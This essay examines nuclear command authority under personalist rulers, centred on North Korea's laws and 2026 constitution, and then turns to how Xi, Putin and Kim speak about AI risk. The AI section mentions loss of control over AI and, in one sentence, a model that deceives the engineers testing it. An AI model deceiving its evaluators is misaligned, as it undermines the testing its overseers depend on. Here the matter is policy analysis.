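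They also argue that strict one-man command suits only an all-or-nothing attack. Limited strikes require somebody to judge the enemy's response and decide whether to continue. If Kim released his forces and then died, there might be nobody left with the authority to stop them.

### The laws of 2013 and 2022

North Korea's April 2013 law described its nuclear weapons as "just means for defense" and reserved the final order to use them for the supreme commander of the army, Kim Jong Un. Cheon concluded in *DPRK's NC3 System* that it was clear who had final approval, but that many questions about the command system remained unanswered.

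The assembly replaced this law on 8 September 2022. The new law moved the launch decision from the supreme commander to the president of state affairs, though Kim held both posts, and created a state nuclear command organization to assist him. Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defence researcher, argues in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* that the change lets political as well as military considerations shape the decision. Jun Bong-geun, a professor at South Korea's diplomatic academy, expects the new organization to have only a nominal role (*APLN's Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*). Jun is probably right, because the law reserves "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons for Kim, according to Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*.

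The 2022 law allows nuclear use in five situations:

- an attack with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction;
- a nuclear or non-nuclear attack on the leadership or the nuclear command;
- a deadly attack on important strategic targets;
- a need to keep a war from growing or dragging on;
- a catastrophic crisis that threatens the state or the safety of the people.

In the first three situations, Kim may launch before an attack if he judges one to be near. NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, sees this as a difference from Russian doctrine, which also allows a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks but does not declare a right to act before they happen. IFANS's *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy* (2022) concludes that weapons North Korea had treated as a last resort could now be used first in a conventional war. Jun thinks the final condition is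 broad enough to cover a domestic political or economic crisis.

The law's retaliation clause was new. Under it, if the command system is "placed in danger owing to an attack by hostile forces", "a nuclear strike ..." according to a plan decided in advance, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*.

It is unclear what "automatically" means in practice. Lee compares the clause to Perimeter, a Soviet-built system that can launch a rocket to transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles if the leadership has been destroyed. He thinks reading the clause as giving officers launch authority in advance goes too far. But most of the specialists Smith and Bernstein interviewed before the law passed doubted that a fully automated system would be practical for North Korea. Lee expects North Korea to build one only in the long term, and he describes its early-warning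 system as weak. For now, a standing order that officers would carry out seems more likely than an automated system.

### The constitution of 2026

In September 2023 the assembly added the policy of building up nuclear forces to the constitution. Kim called it a basic law that "no one is allowed to flout", according to DW's *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution* (2023). The article on his powers of command still mentioned only the armed forces in general.

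The assembly revised the constitution again in March 2026. The South Korean government released a version in May, and the North Korean state website Naenara published the full text in November. Reddy (2026), in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*, reports that the Naenara text confirmed the changes reported earlier. Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*, cites a South Korean newspaper's report that this text agreed with the version Seoul had obtained.

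Article 89 now gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, which is another translation of Kim's title. In North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026*, the article adds that he "may delegate" the decision to use these weapons to a state organization in charge of nuclear command. The commentary in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) renders this as "should" delegate, but the translation printed beside it has "may". "Should" would suggest a duty, while "may" leaves the choice to Kim.

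38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) describes this as the power to delegate a nuclear counterstrike in a crisis, but the translated sentence is broader. It does not limit delegation to retaliation or to a crisis, or specify which weapons it covers and whether Kim could take the authority back. Article 89 therefore does not establish which of Arceneaux and Feaver's three types of control North Korea has.

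The sentence also requires Kim to delegate his authority before the command body can use it, so the body does not automatically succeed him. If a surprise attack killed him before he delegated, the 2022 retaliation clause would be the only published basis for a strike.

| Text | Who commands | Role of the command body | If an attack endangers the command system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 law | Kim, as supreme commander | None | No special rule |
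| 2022 law | Kim, as president of state affairs | Assists him | Automatic and immediate strike |
| 2026 constitution | Kim, as chairman of the State Affairs Commission | May receive authority from him | No special rule |

Under other articles, Kim can veto the assembly's laws and remove its deputies, and the assembly can no longer remove him. This probably changes little in practice, since the assembly was already a rubber stamp.

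### Reports of an automatic strike if Kim dies

In May 2026 many news outlets reported that North Korea's new constitution required a nuclear strike if an enemy killed Kim Jong Un. UNITED24 Media's *North Korea adopts law mandating automatic nuclear strike* attributed the story to *The Telegraph*. Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* traced a similar report to a South Korean intelligence briefing. IBTimes UK's *North Korea Vows Immediate Nuclear Strike On Assassination Of Kim Jong Un* called the rule a constitutional "dead hand", but the words it quoted came from Article 3 of the nuclear policy law.

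The claim rests on the retaliation clause in the 2022 law. North Korea Leadership Watch's translation of the constitution contains no such clause. The translation omits two articles, but both belong to the part on the assembly, where a launch order would be unlikely to appear. IBTimes UK also linked the timing to the assassination of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. His death may have encouraged Kim to add the sentence on delegation, but it cannot explain the retaliation clause, which was written more than three years earlier.

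The launch clause in the 2022 law applies when an attack endangers the command system, whether or not Kim dies. The headlines also misdescribe this condition. The clause might apply if Kim survived an air raid that damaged his command posts, but not if he died of a heart attack.

### Deterring an attempt to kill Kim

Both the 2022 clause and the power to delegate seem meant to convince the United States and South Korea that killing Kim would not save them from a nuclear attack. According to the Arms Control Association, their forces have used joint exercises to practise killing him. When the assembly passed the law, Kim cited Kill Chain as a sign that the situation was getting worse. A second article in 19FortyFive calls the automatic release of nuclear weapons the law's most important new declaration.

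This threat works only if Kim's enemies believe that some weapons and crews would survive him and that the crews would obey. Obedience is harder to guarantee, because a dead ruler can't reward or punish anyone, and officers who fired on his behalf could expect to die in the American response. Smith and Bernstein suggest exploiting this weakness by telling North Korean commanders that they will be held responsible for any nuclear use and rewarded for restraint. The word "automatically" may be meant to remove doubt about their obedience by implying that no officer would have a choice.

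The threat probably makes a peacetime assassination less attractive, but once a war had begun, it could make an attack on the weapons more attractive. If American and South Korean commanders thought that North Korean officers already had permission to fire, they would have more reason to destroy the launchers immediately, and the officers, expecting this, would be more likely to fire first.

### False alarms and broken communications

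The wording of the 2022 law could allow a nuclear launch based on a mistake. Kim can order a strike if he judges that an attack is near, and the retaliation clause requires only that the command system be in danger. Because North Korea's early warning is weak, his officers might mistake a large exercise or a conventional raid for an attempt to kill him. Mao made a similar misjudgment in 1969, when he feared that the arrival of Soviet negotiators was cover for an attack.

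An officer who loses contact with Pyongyang can't easily tell whether Kim is dead or a cable has failed. The problem would be worst at sea. Some of Smith and Bernstein's interviewees thought that North Korean submarine captains might sail in a crisis with orders to fire unless they received a cancellation within a set time. A broken radio could then start a nuclear war. Other interviewees thought Kim would consider such orders too risky.

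A subordinate could also make the wrong decision even if the equipment worked. A local commander who was losing a battle might use a tactical nuclear weapon earlier than Kim wanted. South Korean forces might bomb what they believed were conventional missiles and hit nuclear ones stored with them, and the surviving crews could conclude that the attack on the nuclear force had begun. If the government then collapsed, rival factions might each hold some of the weapons.

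Smith and Bernstein ranked the arrangements by how dangerous they would be for the United States and South Korea. They suggested that the least dangerous might be for Kim to keep sole authority until late in a war, and that the most dangerous would be for officers to have advance permission to use tactical weapons in battle. On this ranking, concentrating power in one leader lowers the risk of an accidental launch, even though it makes personalist rule alarming in other ways. But it also leaves the decision to launch dependent on Kim's judgment and makes him a more tempting target.

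### Published rules and actual practice

These texts do not show how North Korea would launch its weapons in practice. 38 North thinks Article 89 probably just publicizes plans that have existed for years, including plans for what to do if the leadership is attacked. The Institute for the Study of War sees it as a step towards a more decentralized system but says it is unclear whether Kim would actually delegate. Both readings are possible, because a ruler could publish a law that lets him delegate and never use it, or could have given secret orders long before he changed the law.

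North Korean forces have repeatedly rehearsed tactical nuclear strikes on South Korean ports, airbases and command posts. Han believes these exercises demonstrate advanced skill in authenticating orders and handling weapons. That seems too confident, because North Korea chooses which drills to publicize, and a rehearsal with working radios shows little about what crews would do under bombardment. Most of the people Smith and Bernstein interviewed in 2022 thought that North Korean statements about nuclear command were still aspirations.

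Even official foreign assessments rely on North Korea's own declarations. The US Defense Intelligence Agency, quoted by Smith and Bernstein, judged that only Kim can release the weapons, but it based this judgment on his policy statements and legislation. Outsiders do not know whether his forces store warheads separately from missiles, whether the weapons have electronic locks, or who would command them if he were out of reach. When Kim and his sister flew to Singapore to meet Trump in 2018, some analysts guessed that he had left Choe Ryong Hae, a senior party official, in charge of the arsenal.

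## Comparisons with other dictators and with elected leaders

The histories of Mao, Khrushchev and the Kims cannot by themselves show that personalist rule makes leaders take nuclear risks. Historians study these men partly because they alarmed the world. They also all led communist states and faced an American arsenal far stronger than their own, and these facts might explain their conduct just as well as personalist rule does. Separating these causes requires knowing whether other dictators behaved the same way and whether elected leaders behaved differently.

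### Who tries to build a bomb

In their 2012 draft, Way and Weeks compared regimes in more than 180 countries from 1946 to 2009. They treated each year of each regime as one observation and recorded whether the regime was pursuing nuclear weapons that year. The table gives the result for each of their two lists of nuclear programs.

| List of nuclear programs | Share of personalist regime-years spent pursuing the bomb | Share for all other regimes |
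|---|---|---|
| Jo and Gartzke | 5.4 percent | 2.7 percent |
| Singh and Way, updated | 7 percent | 2.1 percent |

These raw rates could mislead if personalist rulers live in more dangerous regions, so the draft uses logistic regression, which estimates the odds of an outcome while holding other conditions constant. Way and Weeks measured danger by counting a country's land borders, since a ruler rarely changes those. They left wars and rivalries out of their main models because personalist rulers tend to start conflicts, and controlling for those conflicts would distort the estimate of personalist rule's effect. After they allowed for wealth and military resources and dropped the smallest economies, the odds of pursuing the bomb were still five to six times as high for personalist regimes as for other regimes. The effect remained when they left out North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Libya.

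However, counting years of pursuit gives extra weight to states that fail to get the bomb. A state leaves the data when it succeeds, while Libya, which never did, adds a year of pursuit for every year from 1970 to 2003. Way and Weeks therefore also estimated the chance that a regime would start a program in a given year, and found it 2.4 to 3.2 times as high for personalist regimes. This result is less certain because the two lists of programs contain only 17 and 15 starts. In the simplest models, if regime type made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance 7 to 9 percent of the time.

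The percentages in the table come from Way and Weeks's draft. Their published 2014 article has the same main conclusion, that personalist regimes are "substantially more likely" to pursue nuclear weapons.

The finding provides little evidence about what rulers do with nuclear weapons once they have them. The main analysis drops states once they acquire the weapons, so it includes none of Khrushchev's years in power, none of Mao's after 1964 and none of the Kims' after 2006.

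The cause may also lie in the ruler's past rather than in his regime. *When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz 2013) compared 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000. Those who had taken part in a rebellion were about 6.4 times as likely to pursue nuclear weapons, after controlling for regime type and civil war. Fuhrmann and Horowitz argue that former rebels value independence, distrust allies' promises and are used to taking risks. Their examples include Mao and Charles de Gaulle, the elected French president who wanted a bomb that did not depend on Washington. The explanation fits Mao and Kim Il-sung, who had both been guerrillas, but not Kim Jong-il or Kim Jong-un, who inherited power and continued the program.

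Some statistical work on states with "latent" nuclear capability, meaning that they can enrich uranium or separate plutonium but have not built a bomb, bears more directly on how rulers behave. Between 1945 and 2000, such states were more likely than others to start military disputes, and the effect was stronger the more personalist the regime. One explanation is that latent capability makes rulers feel safer from retaliation, and a personalist ruler has nobody to tell him he is wrong. But the effect was statistically distinguishable from zero only for regimes scoring above about 0.66 on a personalism scale from 0 to 1, and then only by a lenient standard. The risks were also small. For an average pair of states, latency raised the yearly chance that one would start a dispute with the other from about 15 to 21 in 100,000. Many of these disputes involved threats or minor clashes, so the result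 is weak evidence about nuclear war.

### Wanting the bomb and building it

Narang and Sagan argue that personalist dictators are more likely to want nuclear weapons but less able to build them. They explain this "personalist paradox" largely by the dictators' fear of being overthrown. A strong army gives generals the means to remove a dictator, whereas a nuclear program puts military power in the hands of scientists and may also deter a foreign invasion. But fear of a coup also leads the dictator to weaken the institutions that the program needs.

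Iraq and Libya are the usual comparisons. Braut-Hegghammer's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* examines both to explain why some dictators succeed and others fail. She argues that weak state institutions hindered both programs, and that the rulers did not want to strengthen them. The Iraqi design was so poor that a finished bomb might have exploded if it fell off a truck.

The updated dates that Way and Weeks use make it possible to compare how long different governments took.

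| State | Pursuit began | First bomb, or end of program | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union under Stalin | 1945 | Bomb in 1949 | 4 |
| China under Mao | 1955 | Bomb in 1964 | 9 |
| North Korea under the Kims | 1980 | Bomb in 2006 | 26 |
| Libya under Gaddafi | 1970 | Ended in 2003 | 33 |
| Iraq under Saddam Hussein | 1982 | Ended in 1995 | 13 |
| Britain | 1947 | Bomb in 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1954 | Bomb in 1960 | 6 |
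| India | 1964 | Bomb in 1988 | 24 |

Stalin's program took about as long as those of Britain and France, and Mao's only a few years longer. Both men dominated their governments but ruled through large party states that could carry out their orders. Stalin also had spies inside the American program, and Mao had Soviet help at the start. India, a democracy for almost the whole period, took nearly as long as North Korea, partly because it exploded a device in 1974 and then waited more than a decade to assemble weapons. The paradox therefore fits Gaddafi and Saddam much better than Stalin or Mao. A future dictator's chances of building nuclear weapons may depend more on the strength of the state beneath him than on his personal power.

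Narang and Sagan also write that only personalist dictatorships have tried to build nuclear weapons after signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Whether this is true depends on how one classifies Iran, which belongs to the treaty and, according to Way and Weeks, pursued the bomb from 1985. Way and Weeks do not count Iran as personalist, though they acknowledge that many scholars would for the years under Ayatollah Khomeini.

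### Bad information and wounded pride

Rose McDermott, a political scientist, argues in a chapter of the book edited by Narang and Sagan that personalist leaders are harder to deter. They choose advisers for loyalty, so they hear little unwelcome information, and over time they forget how much they are missing. Nobody around them can offset a flaw such as paranoia or narcissism. They also need to suspect plots, since losing power may mean prison or death.

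McDermott pays special attention to pride and shame. In experiments in the United States, India, Israel and 15 small-scale societies, people's shame at an act closely matched how much others in their community would think less of them for it. Other experiments showed that people could feel shame when a group excluded them, even if they had contributed their fair share. McDermott infers that a dictator is likely to seek revenge if an opponent humiliates him in public, and that this could turn a crisis into a war.

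The experiments tested ordinary people, so applying their results to dictators with nuclear weapons is a guess, though a reasonable one. If shame works the same way everywhere, it should also affect elected leaders, and McDermott cites research on how shame and humiliation influenced American presidents over Vietnam. She argues that dictators differ because fewer people can stop them from acting on their shame.

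In recorded conversations, Saddam Hussein said that people would have called him stupid if he had used his chemical and biological weapons when his regime's survival was not at stake. McDermott takes this to mean that he cared more about his reputation than about the destruction, but he was also describing a sensible rule, which he followed in the 1991 Gulf War. However, he appears to have given officers advance permission to use chemical weapons if an attack destroyed his leadership. North Korea's 2022 law makes a similar threat with nuclear weapons.

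Bad information is also a problem in less personalist regimes. When Soviet officers kept quiet about Cuba's palm trees in 1962, Khrushchev's colleagues could still remove him. Fear of contradicting a leader can distort advice even when he can be removed.

### Whether nuclear states learn caution

According to a more hopeful theory, the first years after a state gets nuclear weapons are the most dangerous. Its leaders then learn, perhaps through a frightening crisis, that the weapons deter invasion but are good for little else, and they become more careful. If so, Kim Jong Un's threats may be temporary.

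Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller dispute this in another chapter of Narang and Sagan's book. They point out that secrecy keeps most of the evidence from people who might learn from it, and that the evidence is hard to interpret. For example, historians still argue about whether the atomic bombs made Japan surrender in 1945. A government may also learn the wrong lesson. North Korea could reasonably conclude that its weapons won it concessions from the United States. And if one state becomes more restrained, a rival may take advantage of that restraint.

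In February 1999, nine months after India and Pakistan tested nuclear devices, their leaders signed a declaration promising to reduce the risk of war. Within months, Pakistani troops had seized positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. Pakistan apparently expected its new weapons to limit India's response. It lost the fighting but then relied more heavily on threats to use nuclear weapons first. India became more willing to strike back, and in 2019 its aircraft bombed a target inside Pakistan. Each country had at most 40 warheads in 2000 and about 150 by 2020.

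The record of the superpowers is more mixed. The United States had 19 accidents involving nuclear weapons in the 1950s, 12 in the 1960s and only one between 1970 and 1980, which suggests that its forces learned to handle them more safely. Yet in 1979 someone put a training tape into an American warning computer, and officers concluded that a large Soviet attack was under way. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, was minutes from waking the president when the officers found the mistake.

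Experience with nuclear weapons did not make Khrushchev, Mao or the Kims steadily more careful. The Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for 13 years when Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba. Mao approved the attack on Soviet border guards more than four years after China's first test. North Korea widened its published conditions for nuclear use 16 years after its first test. Khrushchev did become more cautious after Cuba, but he fell from power two years later, and the lessons one ruler learns from a crisis may be lost when he leaves office. Elected leaders can also learn poorly, since both India and Pakistan had elected governments during the Kargil fighting.

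### How little non-use proves

No personalist ruler has used a nuclear weapon in war, which is reassuring, but there have been few years in which one could have.

| Rulers | Period with nuclear weapons | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Stalin | August 1949 to March 1953 | 3.5 |
| Mao | October 1964 to September 1976 | 11.9 |
| Kim Jong-il and Kim Jong-un | October 2006 to December 2026 | 20.2 |
| Total | | 35.6 |

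Statisticians have a simple rule for events that have never happened. Suppose the chance of nuclear use is the same every year, p. The chance of n years without use is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p reasonably compatible with the record is the one that would give n years without use only 5 percent of the time. When p is small, this is about 3/n.

With 35.6 years, 3/n gives an upper limit of about 8.4 percent on the yearly risk, which would make nuclear use roughly as likely as not within eight years. The true risk may be far lower, but the record cannot rule out one this high. Even at 5 percent a year, there would be about a one-in-six chance of no nuclear use over the whole period.

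The limit also depends on which leaders one counts as personalist. Narang and Sagan call Vladimir Putin a personalist authoritarian, and adding the 27 years since he first became Russia's acting president lowers the limit to about 5 percent. Assuming a constant risk is also unrealistic, because most of the danger falls in a few weeks of crisis, and Kim Jong Un has far more usable weapons today than his father had in 2006.

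The same calculation gives a much lower limit for democracies, about 1 percent a year, because the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India have had nuclear weapons for a combined total of more than 300 years since the bombing of Nagasaki without using them. But the limit is lower mainly because the record is longer, and starting the count after Nagasaki leaves out the only two nuclear attacks in history, both by the United States. The record of non-use therefore gives no good reason to think that either kind of leader is safer.

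### American presidents and nuclear risk

Several American presidents threatened or risked nuclear war in ways that resemble the dictators' conduct. In March 1955, during the first crisis over the islands near Taiwan, a reporter asked Dwight Eisenhower whether the United States would use tactical nuclear weapons in a war in Asia. He answered that against strictly military targets he saw no reason not to use them "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". Mao spoke of small stacks of atom bombs during the same crisis, and both men publicly made nuclear weapons sound less terrible than they were.

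Eisenhower was more careful in practice. When Mao shelled Jinmen in 1958, American commanders had plans for nuclear strikes on Chinese airfields, but Eisenhower insisted that any fighting begin with conventional weapons. He was also threatening China when it had no bomb, although its Soviet ally did.

John F. Kennedy faced a much greater danger in October 1962. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later said that the odds of the Soviets going to war had seemed "somewhere between one out of three and even". Khrushchev had put the risk of war over Berlin at less than 5 percent in 1961. Neither man calculated his figure, and Kennedy gave his after the danger had passed, when a high number made his success look greater. If both meant what they said, Kennedy, the elected leader, knowingly accepted a higher risk than Khrushchev did.

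Khrushchev bore more responsibility for the danger because he had created the crisis by sending the missiles in secret, but Kennedy also had a choice. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told him on the first day that the missiles did not greatly change the military balance. Kennedy still insisted on their removal and threatened full retaliation against the Soviet Union if anyone fired a missile from Cuba at any country in the Americas. According to Robert Kennedy's memoir, the brothers agreed that Congress would have impeached the president if he had not acted. Fear of losing office may have pushed Kennedy to take a risk, as fear of his colleagues' criticism may have pushed Khrushchev.

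Kennedy used advice much better than Khrushchev did. He leaned towards an air strike on the first day, but chose a blockade after his advisers had argued for nearly a week. He later declined to retaliate when a U-2 was shot down, and secretly offered to remove the missiles from Turkey. The Presidium had approved Khrushchev's plan within days, without comparable debate.

Richard Nixon avoided that kind of debate by keeping his nuclear alert secret from the public and Congress. He put American nuclear forces on alert in October 1969, and late that month bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols over Alaska. He hoped Soviet leaders would think he might do something drastic in Vietnam and press North Vietnam to make peace, but Soviet leaders did not change their policy. Lin Biao put China's missiles on alert in the same month, so the Soviet government faced two nuclear opponents preparing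 their forces at once. Bell and Miller write that Nixon more than once considered using nuclear weapons in Vietnam.

The American system gave Nixon unusual freedom in nuclear decisions. A president needs Congress to pass a budget but can order a nuclear strike alone. In January 2021 General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, worried about what Donald Trump might do, told officers to contact him before carrying out any such order. Narang and Sagan report that Milley acknowledged the president's legal right to order a strike. An American president's formal power to launch is thus closer to Kim Jong Un's than the difference between their political systems suggests.

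These episodes were hand-picked, as were the cases of Mao, Khrushchev and the Kims, so they show that elected leaders can be reckless with nuclear weapons but not how often they are. Even so, they make it hard to say that autocrats in general take greater nuclear risks. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that personalist rulers are more likely to seek the bomb and less likely to hear that a plan is bad before they act on it.

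### Whether nuclear weapons restrain every leader

The opposing view is that the bomb matters more than the person who controls it. If both sides have weapons that would survive a first strike, starting a nuclear war is suicidal, and even a cruel or vain ruler usually wants to live. This would explain why leaders as different as Khrushchev, Mao and Kennedy all grew more careful once war seemed close. It would also explain why Mao's famine is a poor guide to what he would have done with a nuclear weapon, since the famine never threatened his own life.

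Narang and Sagan accept that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious but doubt that this caution is enough. Fear of retaliation cannot explain why nuclear states have not used their weapons against countries without them. No nuclear power since 1945 has faced a threat serious enough that using the bomb might have seemed worth it, so nobody knows how well the restraint would hold. Restraint also depends on a leader believing that his weapons would survive an attack, and Kim Jong Un may not believe that about his own.

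Fear of destruction does little to restrain a leader who thinks an attack has already begun. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency service mistakenly warned of an incoming missile and said it was not a drill. American leaders did not respond with force, because other warning systems showed nothing and the operators soon admitted the error. Narang and Sagan ask what would have happened if the same mistake had occurred in North Korea, which had no warning satellites to check it against and had reason to fear an American attack. An official there might have risked his life by admitting such an error.

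## What autocratic leaders say and do about AI catastrophe

In July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's leader, spoke publicly about the risk of losing control of AI. He has also told his party to win superiority in the technology. Vladimir Putin wants limits on what AI may do without a human, but he worries more openly about foreign technology that Russia does not control. Kim Jong Un wants AI in his weapons, and in his reported remarks about AI he mentions no danger from the technology itself.

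### How personalist Xi, Putin and Kim are

Kim fits the definition of a personalist ruler best, because his assembly no longer has even the formal power to remove him. Narang and Sagan count Putin as personalist too, and a constitutional change in 2020 allows him to remain president until 2036.

Xi is harder to classify because he governs through a large party that still works as an institution. In 2018 China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, a change that the political scientist Susan Shirk called a return to personalistic rule. Xi took a third term as party leader in 2022 and filled the top leadership with allies. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, one of the two generals directly below Xi in the military command, and three months later the defence ministry announced an investigation of the other, Zhang Youxia. Several of these steps would raise Xi's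 score on Song and Wright's index. But nobody outside the leadership knows whether his colleagues could still remove him, as Khrushchev's did.

China is also the only one of the three countries whose companies build AI models close to the best in the world. If Xi talks about the dangers more than Putin or Kim does, the reason may be China's technology rather than its ruling party.

### Xi's warnings from 2024 to July 2026

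On 16 November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima and agreed for the first time that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had suspended nuclear arms control talks that July over American arms sales to Taiwan, so even a one-sentence agreement was progress. But it includes no means of verification, and it does not cover AI that gives leaders warnings or advice, so a human could still order a launch because software wrongly reported an attack. Xi also gave up little by agreeing, since a ruler who has gathered so much power has his own reasons for not letting a machine fire his missiles.

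Xi next addressed the subject on 25 April 2025, at a Politburo study session. At these sessions an expert gives a lecture and Xi then makes a speech. Only one earlier session, in 2018, had been about AI. The official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), quotes Xi as saying that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunities. He called for faster lawmaking and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Most of the summary concerns how China can get ahead. It reports that the members "listened studiously" to the lecture and discussed it, but omits what they said, whereas historians have far better evidence of the discussions in Khrushchev's Presidium.

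Specialists disagreed about how much had changed. In a *Forum* of short comments on the session from DigiChina, a Stanford University project, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called Xi's phrase his most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns so far. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organization in Beijing, agreed that Chinese leaders had never before called the risks unprecedented. But they thought Xi was mostly repeating existing policy with more emphasis, because the 2018 session had already included a call for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI.

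Helen Toner, of Georgetown University, was more sceptical. She pointed out that the summary did not mention large language models, AI agents or superintelligence, and that the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, came from an older branch of the field. Xi also did not specify which danger he meant. He could have been thinking of a system that escapes human control, a cyberattack or a chatbot that criticizes the party.

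In January 2026 Xi gave another warning at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. He was more specific that July in his opening address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and referred explicitly to loss of control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, says this was his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. The speech was also public, whereas outsiders had seen only summaries of his most detailed earlier remarks.

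Xi asked for new laws, risk monitoring and emergency plans. He had asked for the same things fifteen months earlier, which suggests that these either did not exist yet or did not satisfy him.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed that Xi gave safety a prominent place in the speech, although Chinese leaders usually leave it until the end. Lu suggests that the motive may be influence rather than fear, because as Chinese models approach the frontier, China's leaders can win influence abroad by showing that they share foreign concerns. Xi may well have meant what he said, but he was also trying to attract developing countries to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China was launching in Shanghai.

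### What Chinese leaders mean by "control"

Arcesati writes that "controllable" has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy but that its meaning varies widely. Three phrases in the speeches and summaries show this range.

| Chinese phrase | Usual translation | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *zizhu kekong* | "autonomously controllable" | Chips and software that do not depend on foreign suppliers |
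| *anquan, kekao, kekong* | "safe, reliable, and controllable" | Systems that work as intended, resist attack or stay within the party's limits |
| *shikong* | "loss of control" | Probably AI systems that behave in ways people did not intend |

The first phrase has nothing to do with catastrophe. Xi used it in April 2025 when he called on China to master advanced chips and basic software for AI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, another DigiChina contributor, reads this as a response to American technology controls. The second phrase is ambiguous even in Chinese, because *anquan* can mean "safe" or "secure".

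The third phrase best supports the view that Xi worries about controlling AI systems themselves. In Shanghai he also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, and Arcesati thinks "inherent" could refer to flaws in how developers design models. Wagner and Zhou add that Chinese standards bodies and national security experts increasingly discuss advanced risks, including threats to human existence.

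Wagner and Zhou found that China's regulations in 2025 dealt mainly with political content, privacy and bias. Arcesati doubts that Chinese leaders share many AI safety researchers' worry that a very capable system might pursue its own aims. The day before Xi's speech, the party's top theory journal published an essay that defined human control more broadly, to include preserving people's judgment and power in a world full of AI.

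Xi probably means both kinds of control. A party that tolerates no rival organization has good reason to fear a machine it cannot switch off, and some measures, such as testing and registering models, serve both purposes. But a model might refuse every forbidden political question and still deceive the engineers testing it, and testing it on party doctrine would not reveal the deception.

### The talks with Trump

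Xi again called for human control of AI at the White House on 24 September 2026, saying that the two countries had the ability and the duty to ensure that its development is "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump had written on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two leaders agreed to create a channel for discussing AI safety.

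Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes much the same division as at their earlier meeting, with the autocrat asking for limits on AI and the elected leader resisting them. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation.

On 20 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, announced a further understanding in a television interview. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then, more narrowly, that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The narrower promise would not cover most drone strikes, because they are not major operations. A person could also be "involved"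 by approving a long list of targets that AI had chosen, with only seconds to look at each.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the understanding. The Lima agreement covered only nuclear weapons, but the White House put it in writing.

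### What China requires of its developers

China has regulated generative AI since August 2023. Companies that offer it to the public must keep out material that threatens the socialist system. If their services could influence public opinion, they must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. These rules do not apply to systems that have not been offered to the public in China, so a developer can train a powerful model and use it internally without meeting them, even though people could lose control of a system before its release.

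Lu describes as modest the requirements on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that companies build applications on. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects the July speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

The state pushes development much harder. In April 2025 Xi said China needed to "win superiority" in AI and listed ways to do it, including advanced chips, computing centres, tax policy, government purchasing and AI lessons at every stage of education. A government plan issued that August aimed for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

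Analysts interpret this ambition differently. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thinks China hopes to win by using AI throughout its economy rather than racing towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Triolo believes Chinese leaders see falling behind as an existential threat and have joined a contest for supremacy. If Loke is right, China has less reason to rush out a system that nobody understands. But the two aims may soon merge, because the agents China wants to spread through its economy get more useful as they become more capable and independent.

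China's support for open models is further evidence of how worried its leaders are. Anyone can download and alter such a model, and its developer cannot take it back. Xi reaffirmed his support for open-source AI in Shanghai, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a powerful new model, Kimi K3. Schaefer says open models appeal to China because cheap Chinese models could make other countries dependent on its technology. A leader who greatly feared misuse would be less willing to support open models for that benefit. Media reports suggest that China may restrict foreign access to some models, but Arcesati cannot tell whether officials are worried about safety or about giving away valuable technology.

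### Putin's fear of dependence

Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In a February 2024 interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson, he compared AI to nuclear weapons. He said that AI research could not be stopped, any more than the use of gunpowder could, but that countries would agree to regulate it once they recognized the threat, as the nuclear powers had done when they saw that their weapons could destroy humanity. A year earlier, however, Putin had suspended Russia's part in New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals.

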